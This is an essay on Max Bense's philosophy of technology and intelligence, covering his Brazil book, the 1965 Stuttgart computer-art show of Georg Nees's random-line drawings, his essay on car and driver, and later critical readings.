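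Bense continued to use the word *Intelligenz* for people, not machines, even after he stopped treating theorems as the mark of a person alone. That change came in the year of the treatise, when *The projects of generative aesthetics* (Bense, 1965) proposed to create departures from the norm "through theorems and programmes". Bense (1980) called Gotthard Günther, a German-American philosopher who worked on logic for cybernetics, a new kind of "philosophical *Intelligenz*" because Günther combined historical and theoretical argument with speculation from technology and theology. The phrase describes a whole thinker, with a history and motives, rather than a faculty alone.

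Bense's book about Brazil, *Brasilianische Intelligenz* ("Brazilian *Intelligenz*"), is the closest parallel because it appeared in the same year and has the same key word in its title. Subtitled "A Cartesian Reflection", it grew out of his contact with the Brazilian concrete poets, who arranged words on the page as visual and acoustic material. The poet Eugen Gomringer put Bense in touch with them in 1959, and Bense exhibited their work in Stuttgart that year. One of them, Haroldo de Campos, then arranged for the Brazilian government to invite Bense and Walther to lecture. They first went in 1961 and returned in each of the next three years.

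Leopold compares the book, which consists of short paragraphs, to a travel diary. Bense dedicated it to Wladimir Murtinho, a diplomat, and to Bruno Giorgi and Aloísio Magalhães, two artists whose work the Stuttgart gallery showed in 1965 and 1966. Magalhães also designed the cover. In this setting, a country's *Intelligenz* naturally means its thinking people, but the word probably also covers a way of thinking, since the subtitle points to Descartes, whose method of doubt and proof anyone can use. The dedication also shows how broadly Bense defined the *Intelligenz*. None of the three men was a scientist or an engineer, so Bense either no longer made the theorems of 1949 a condition for belonging to it or counted the formal rules of art among them.

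He expected something similar of the public. In a speech for a computer graphics exhibition in November 1965, reprinted as Bense (1990), he asked viewers to add "the effort of the concept" to the pleasure of the senses. Intelligence in this sense is an attitude that people can adopt even if they could not have written the programs.

### People and machines

In 1949 Bense had described people as captives of the technical world, and he wanted a theory that would let them master it without losing sight of themselves. He asked for "an ontology in which there is a very concrete human being", an account of what exists in which individuals do not disappear among functions and relations. By 1951 he sounded more at ease, writing that people use technology to create an environment suited to their double role as natural and mental beings. A heated library would be a simple example, since it warms the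 body and occupies the mind.

Two years after the treatise, Bense wrote the short text "Das Ich, das Auto und die Technik" ("The Self, the Car and Technology"). It begins by distinguishing being from having: you are a self rather than having one, but you have a car and are not one. Bense argued that this difference between car and driver disappears once the car is moving, because we can say of either that it is driving. The driver supplies data by steering and braking, and the car translates the data into movement. He called the moving car a seam at which world and consciousness constantly meet.

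The argument is partly a joke about grammar, since German, like English, uses the same verb for both car and driver. But only the driver chooses where to go, and the difference between them becomes obvious again as soon as the engine fails. Even in Bense's description their roles are unequal, because the self supplies the data and the car processes them. The text is still a useful guide to his view in the mid-1960s. He presents the machine as part of an activity that neither human nor machine could carry out alone, rather than as a slave or a rival that threatens human dignity.

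Bense gave his most ambitious account of this partnership in his 1969 introduction to information aesthetics, the attempt to measure art with the mathematics of communication. He wrote that only anticipated worlds can be programmed, and that only programmable worlds can be built and lived in humanely. People would have to design their artificial surroundings in advance, as a programmer decides what a program will do before running it.

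Brasília is a good test of this idea, though the comparison is not Bense's. It had been the capital for only eighteen months when he first visited Brazil. Planners had designed the city before anyone lived there, but they did not provide adequately for the labourers who built it, many of whom settled in satellite towns outside. An anticipated world suits the people its designers had in mind. Bense's condition is therefore not sufficient for a humane technical world, though it may be necessary, since an unplanned world would be habitable only by luck.

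Hubig drew a second problem from Thomas Mann's novel *Doctor Faustus*. Its hero, the composer Adrian Leverkühn, looks for freedom in a musical system so strict that nothing in it is accidental. The devil teaches him that a finished system becomes part of the world, with its own constraints, and no longer expresses its maker's freedom. The same happens to a city or a computer program once other people depend on it. Hubig concluded that Bense's programme is an ideal nobody can fully achieve, and he warned planners against treating it as a procedure. He still thought it worth keeping, because the alternative was to return to the old ideologies.

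### In what sense the treatise is "concluding"

The claim that Ropohl and Bayer associate with the treatise dates back to at least 1951, when the manifesto opposed those who use power to forbid doubt. *Ein Geräusch in der Straße* repeated it in 1960. Neither man mentions the ethical limits on technology or the archaeology of the technical world that Bense had called for in 1949. But each gave the book no more than a sentence or two, so their silence is no reason to think he had dropped these ideas.

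Repetition would have been typical of Bense. Helmut Kreuzer, a literary scholar who often met him in Stuttgart between 1960 and 1965, said he would have struggled to put Bense's works in chronological order without the copyright dates. Bense thought he had started with most of what he needed. At the end of 1933 he wrote in his diary that his first book, *Raum und Ich* ("Space and Self"), was his "source work", and Walther (1993) agreed that it contained the beginnings of the later ones.

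*Ungehorsam der Ideen* (1965) was apparently the last of Bense's tracts, and it is the last entry in Monoskop's list of his books on philosophy and mathematics. In 1967 he published *Semiotik*, a general theory of signs, and most of his theoretical books after that dealt with signs or aesthetics.

According to Bayer, Bense also attached no value to what he had already dealt with. When Barbara Wichelhaus, a doctoral student, asked him in 1976 to sign her copy of *Semiotik*, he wrote in it that it was "for non-use", since he had published newer books on the subject. Given that he dismissed his own textbook after nine years, he may have meant by "concluding" only that he was finished with the form. He was still concerned with the problem in 1969, when he wrote that people had yet to build a technical world fit for human beings.

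## 1965 to 2026: computer art, criticism and later readings

In the year the treatise appeared, Bense could try out his view of reason and technology on actual machines. On 4 February 1965, the gallery he ran at the Technical College of Stuttgart opened a show of about ten drawings that Georg Nees, a mathematician at Siemens in Erlangen, had made with a computer. The art historian Geiger (2024), in *Bilder, Texte und Computer*, calls it the world's first exhibition of computer art. A New York gallery followed in April with a show that the *New York Times*, unaware of the Stuttgart exhibition, reported as the world premiere. Frieder Nake, another mathematician who became a computer artist, also says the Stuttgart show came first, according to *Quand rechercher c'est faire des vagues* (2024).

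### Nees's sixty lines

The drawings came out the same month in *rot*, a series of booklets that Bense and Walther published themselves, along with Bense's short text on method, *projekte generativer ästhetik*. In it, he defined generative aesthetics as all the operations, rules and theorems for deliberately producing "aesthetic states" in a set of material elements. An aesthetic state is a distribution or arrangement of such elements, for instance of lines on paper or words in a text. Bense compared the method with generative grammar, in which linguists derive the sentences of a language from explicit rules.

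Analysis has to come before production, because a programmer needs an abstract description of what the machine should make. Bense listed four kinds of description. A semiotic description sorts the signs in a work into classes he took from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A metrical one gives distances and proportions, a statistical one gives the frequency of each element, and a topological one shows how elements connect or enclose each other.

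A longer English version of the text, printed in 1971, describes one of Nees's programs in everyday language. The program draws 60 lines inside a rectangle, parallel to its narrow sides. Their positions are random, but more of them fall near the two narrow sides.

Suppose the rectangle lies on its long side, which has the length *L*, and each line runs the full height. A single number *x*, the distance from the left edge, then fixes a line, so the program needs 60 such numbers. A random number generator supplies a value *u* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the program set *x* = *uL*, the lines would on average spread evenly. To crowd them, it has to convert *u* in some other way. Bense does not give Nees's formula, but this one would work:

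*x* = *L*(1 − cos π*u*)/2

A value of 0.5 still puts the line in the middle, but a value of 0.1 puts it about 2.4 per cent of the way across. On average, about 25 of the 60 lines fall in the two outer tenths of the rectangle, compared with 12 if they were spread evenly. The drawing machine then draws a line at each *x*. Nees's rule sets the number of lines, their direction and where they tend to gather, and the generator determines the position of each one.

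Bense used "order" in an unusual sense here. In the 1971 version he called an even distribution of elements disorder and an uneven one order. A text that endlessly repeats the word "is" counts as disorder, and it gains order if a different noun follows each "is". In this sense, the crowding at the edges gives Nees's drawing its order.

Bense also concluded that not even the machine could make the same drawing twice if it used a random generator. That is wrong for the kind of generator he described, which calculates its numbers by a fixed rule and eventually repeats the whole series. If Nees had started it again from the same number, he would have got the same 60 lines. Bense was closer to the truth when he called the uniqueness of such works "pseudo-individual". The method does, however, produce a drawing that its programmer cannot picture in advance.

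### What remained for the human

In November 1965 Wendelin Niedlich's bookshop in Stuttgart showed work by Nees and Nake. In his opening speech (*Computergrafik*), Bense compared them with the computer builder Konrad Zuse and the researcher Béla Julesz, who had used random generators to scatter spots over a surface. Bense ranked Nees and Nake's work higher because they applied chance to a drawing program they had laid down beforehand.

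He therefore looked for the human contribution in the program rather than in the hand that holds the pen. He said that the program is in general a product of consciousness, and so of a human being, but that machines could in a certain respect develop it too. He gave no example of this, and Nees's lines are not one, because Nees thought of the rule himself.

People also choose what to feed into the machine and what to do with the results. Bonitz discusses "jetzt" ("now"), a poem that a Zuse computer produced under Bense's direction in 1959 from a passage in Hegel. Bense also underlined words in the passage by hand to shift its emphasis. Bonitz concludes that for Bense a remainder of human existence always stays in what a computer generates, and that this remainder exercises a power that people need to watch. Nees's drawing shows why they need to watch it, because someone who sees a single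 sheet cannot tell which features Nees decided on and which the generator produced.

### Programmed worlds and the driver's car

In 1969 Bense extended the idea of the program from drawings to the whole human environment. In the closing remarks of his introduction to information aesthetics, he claimed that only anticipated worlds can be programmed, built and humanely lived in. Hubig, whose lecture is in the memorial volume by Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, quoted the passage leading up to this claim. In it, Bense wrote that theoretical thinking has carried the world from a metaphorical into a mathematical state. To him, the mathematical description mattered less than people's ability to use it to construct a future reality in which they can exist as both living and thinking beings.

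Nees's drawing suggests a moderate reading of this. A program can fix a rule and leave most of the results open, as a town plan can fix the streets without deciding who opens a shop. Random numbers fill the open places in the drawing, whereas people in a town can object to the rule, and a humane program would have to let them change it. Bense's formula of 1969 does not mention this. His manifesto of 1951, which describes organisation as a process that never ends, comes nearer to it.

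The Swiss magazine *Du* printed Bense's essay on driver and car in 1970. The English translation, Bense (1970), in *Automobile and Information*, describes how the two grow together. Beginners give the car their whole attention, but with practice they supply the information it needs without thinking, while chatting to a passenger. Bense took this as evidence for the American philosopher William James's view that consciousness is a function and not a substance. He called driver and car "a perfect human-machine team", but insisted that each remains a separate being.

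The team is less perfect than that. Bense himself wrote that the pleasure of driving constantly endangers moral action, and he joked that at top speed one had better abandon such reflections. Only the driver can exercise judgement, so the team has no judgement when the driver stops reflecting.

Near the end of the essay, Bense called the car an immense reservoir of human knowledge. Countless findings, disappointments and decisions about truth and falsity went into making it, and the "intelligence stored within it" makes it receptive to the driver's intelligence. Here the word means the faculty or its products, not the educated class. Bense came close to crediting a machine with intelligence, though the intelligence was that of its designers. He had similarly traced Nees's drawings back to a human program.

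### Hubig's answers to the critics

Hubig's lecture also answers the three objections that Bense's opponents raised, over inherited values, the study of past cultures and the place of feeling.

Hubig used Bense's archaeology of the technical world to answer those who judged technical civilisation by inherited values. In that archaeology, every view of the world has "its own death", so a view that arose and passed away within history cannot judge history from outside. Bense made the individual the judge instead, and considered the world habitable if individuals can still project their own lives into it.

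This reply works against anyone who wants to exempt tradition from examination. Inherited values can still be useful, since a principle can be sound whatever its age. People can still judge a modern court by the ancient rule against punishing the innocent. Bense's respect for the individual is also an inherited value.

Critics of Bense's cold view of past cultures wanted to read them for human intentions and to uphold what the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer called the "nameless authority" of tradition. Hubig replied that Bense counted and measured only to isolate the material of a work, before using semiotics to study what its signs refer to and how someone understands them. Bense therefore used two concepts of information, one for the selection of signals and one for signs. An interpreter who claims to have found a meaning must be able to point to something in the work that corresponds to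 it.

Hubig successfully defends Bense against the charge of reducing art to numbers, and he sets interpreters a fair test. But he also concedes much of the critics' case. The same sentence can be sincere in one setting and ironic in another, so the analyst still has to study the speaker's intentions to tell which it is.

Bense's own practice was also cruder than Hubig's account of it, at least in the 1940s. Zittel's *„Geist ist wesentlich Form“. Max Benses Stilbegriffe* (2019) examined Bense's attempt to find one style in both the art and the mathematics of an age. Bense took geometry as the mark of the Renaissance and the curved line as that of the Baroque, and generalised boldly from these. Zittel judged the result neither original nor consistent and blamed a "hyperrationalist" belief that form is always calculable. The criticism of these writings is well founded, because a label that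 fits a whole age explains little about any one work in it.

Bense's later statistics were better at telling writers apart. He cited a count of James Joyce's *Ulysses* that found 16,432 words occurring once and 4,776 occurring twice. He could use such figures to distinguish Joyce, who draws on a huge vocabulary, from Gertrude Stein, who repeats a small one. The figures describe how an author writes but do not explain why the author writes that way.

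Hubig defended Bense against the charge of letting reason override feeling, drawing on *Doctor Faustus* and Heinrich von Kleist's "On the Marionette Theatre". Kleist's puppets are graceful because they hang from their centre of gravity and do not think. People have lost this grace and could regain it only through more knowledge, which Kleist describes as eating from the tree of knowledge again. Hubig added that civilisation reshaped human drives long ago, and even commercialised them, so no untouched source of feeling remains for reason to suppress. He also pointed out that Bense rejected Gustave Flaubert's view of poetry as an undertaking against civilisation. Bense thought that organisation kept opening up new means of expression.

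Reason may still be able to override feelings, even if Hubig is right that no feeling is untouched. Mourners at a funeral follow customs they did not invent, but their grief is still their own. Hubig conceded that the will to complete organisation has drawbacks, and he quoted Bense's early remark that in mathematics the human element has sunk "to a minimum".

The 1965 exhibition speech supports the charge better than anything in the lecture. In it Bense said that the "vital-emotional" conception of art belonged to the past, and he justified experimental art by ideas that the intellect can control. He contrasted computer graphics with paintings by chimpanzees, which researchers had encouraged to paint to study the biology of art. Random numbers make a drawing as unpredictable as the impulses he dismissed would, but they cannot replace those impulses, because an impulse also reveals something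 about the person who has it. Bense's aesthetics of 1965 left very little room for the feeling individual, although his philosophy had made some.

### Readings since 1990

By 1990 the machines Bense wrote about in his 1955 foreword were in offices, schools and homes, and almost 50,000 people in West Germany were studying for a diploma in computer science. Gunzenhäuser, a former student of Bense, cited these facts in a volume of tributes to him and called him a pioneer of computer science education. For years, he wrote, people had asked only whether computer products were feasible, efficient and economical. He urged those responsible for teaching the subject to examine Bense's ideas on technical education critically and "finally" put them into practice, and to take up his ethics as well. By writing "finally", he admitted that the educational programme of "Technical Existence" was still largely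 a proposal after four decades.

Dieter Rudolf Knoell had judged Bense more harshly in a 1986 polemic. According to Bonitz, Knoell accused Bense of making technology absolute and ignoring ideology. Bettina Thiers answered in 2019 that Bense had turned to technology to understand it. She placed him between conservative critics of technology such as Arnold Gehlen and left-wing ones such as Adorno. Thiers has the better case, since Bense's 1951 manifesto was largely an attack on ideologies.

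More recent scholars have mostly asked which of Bense's ideas are still useful. In *Max Bense. Weltprogrammierung*, Uhl and Zittel (2018) collected essays that test concepts such as "technical existence" against the computer age. According to the publisher's description, a theory of the information society still has to be developed. Zittel criticizes Bense but thinks that his theory of texts goes well beyond the foundations that the digital humanities, which study culture with computers, have developed so far. *Max Bense as a Visionary* (2024) credits Bense with inspiring Nees and Nake and asks whether his theory still works for early twenty-first-century images. These studies offer little help with *Ungehorsam der Ideen* itself, because Bonitz covers only the period up to 1956 and the 1965 book that Zittel cites is a different, much longer one.

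Geiger connects Bense with present-day artificial intelligence. He begins with ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, and with commentators who waver between awe and existential fear at self-learning networks that write texts and make pictures. He finds Bense's 1955 prediction of intellectual unrest almost prophetic. Geiger is not impartial, since he had known Bense since childhood and travelled through the United States with him in 1987, but the prediction does match the reactions he describes.

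The foreword is less far-sighted about how such machines would work than Bense's aside of November 1965 that machines might also help to develop the program. Nees wrote his rules himself, whereas a self-learning network forms many of its own from examples. Geiger instead stresses the foreword's practical advice that one must decide "to take note of the matter", which he regards as the guideline Bense followed whenever he met a new technology.
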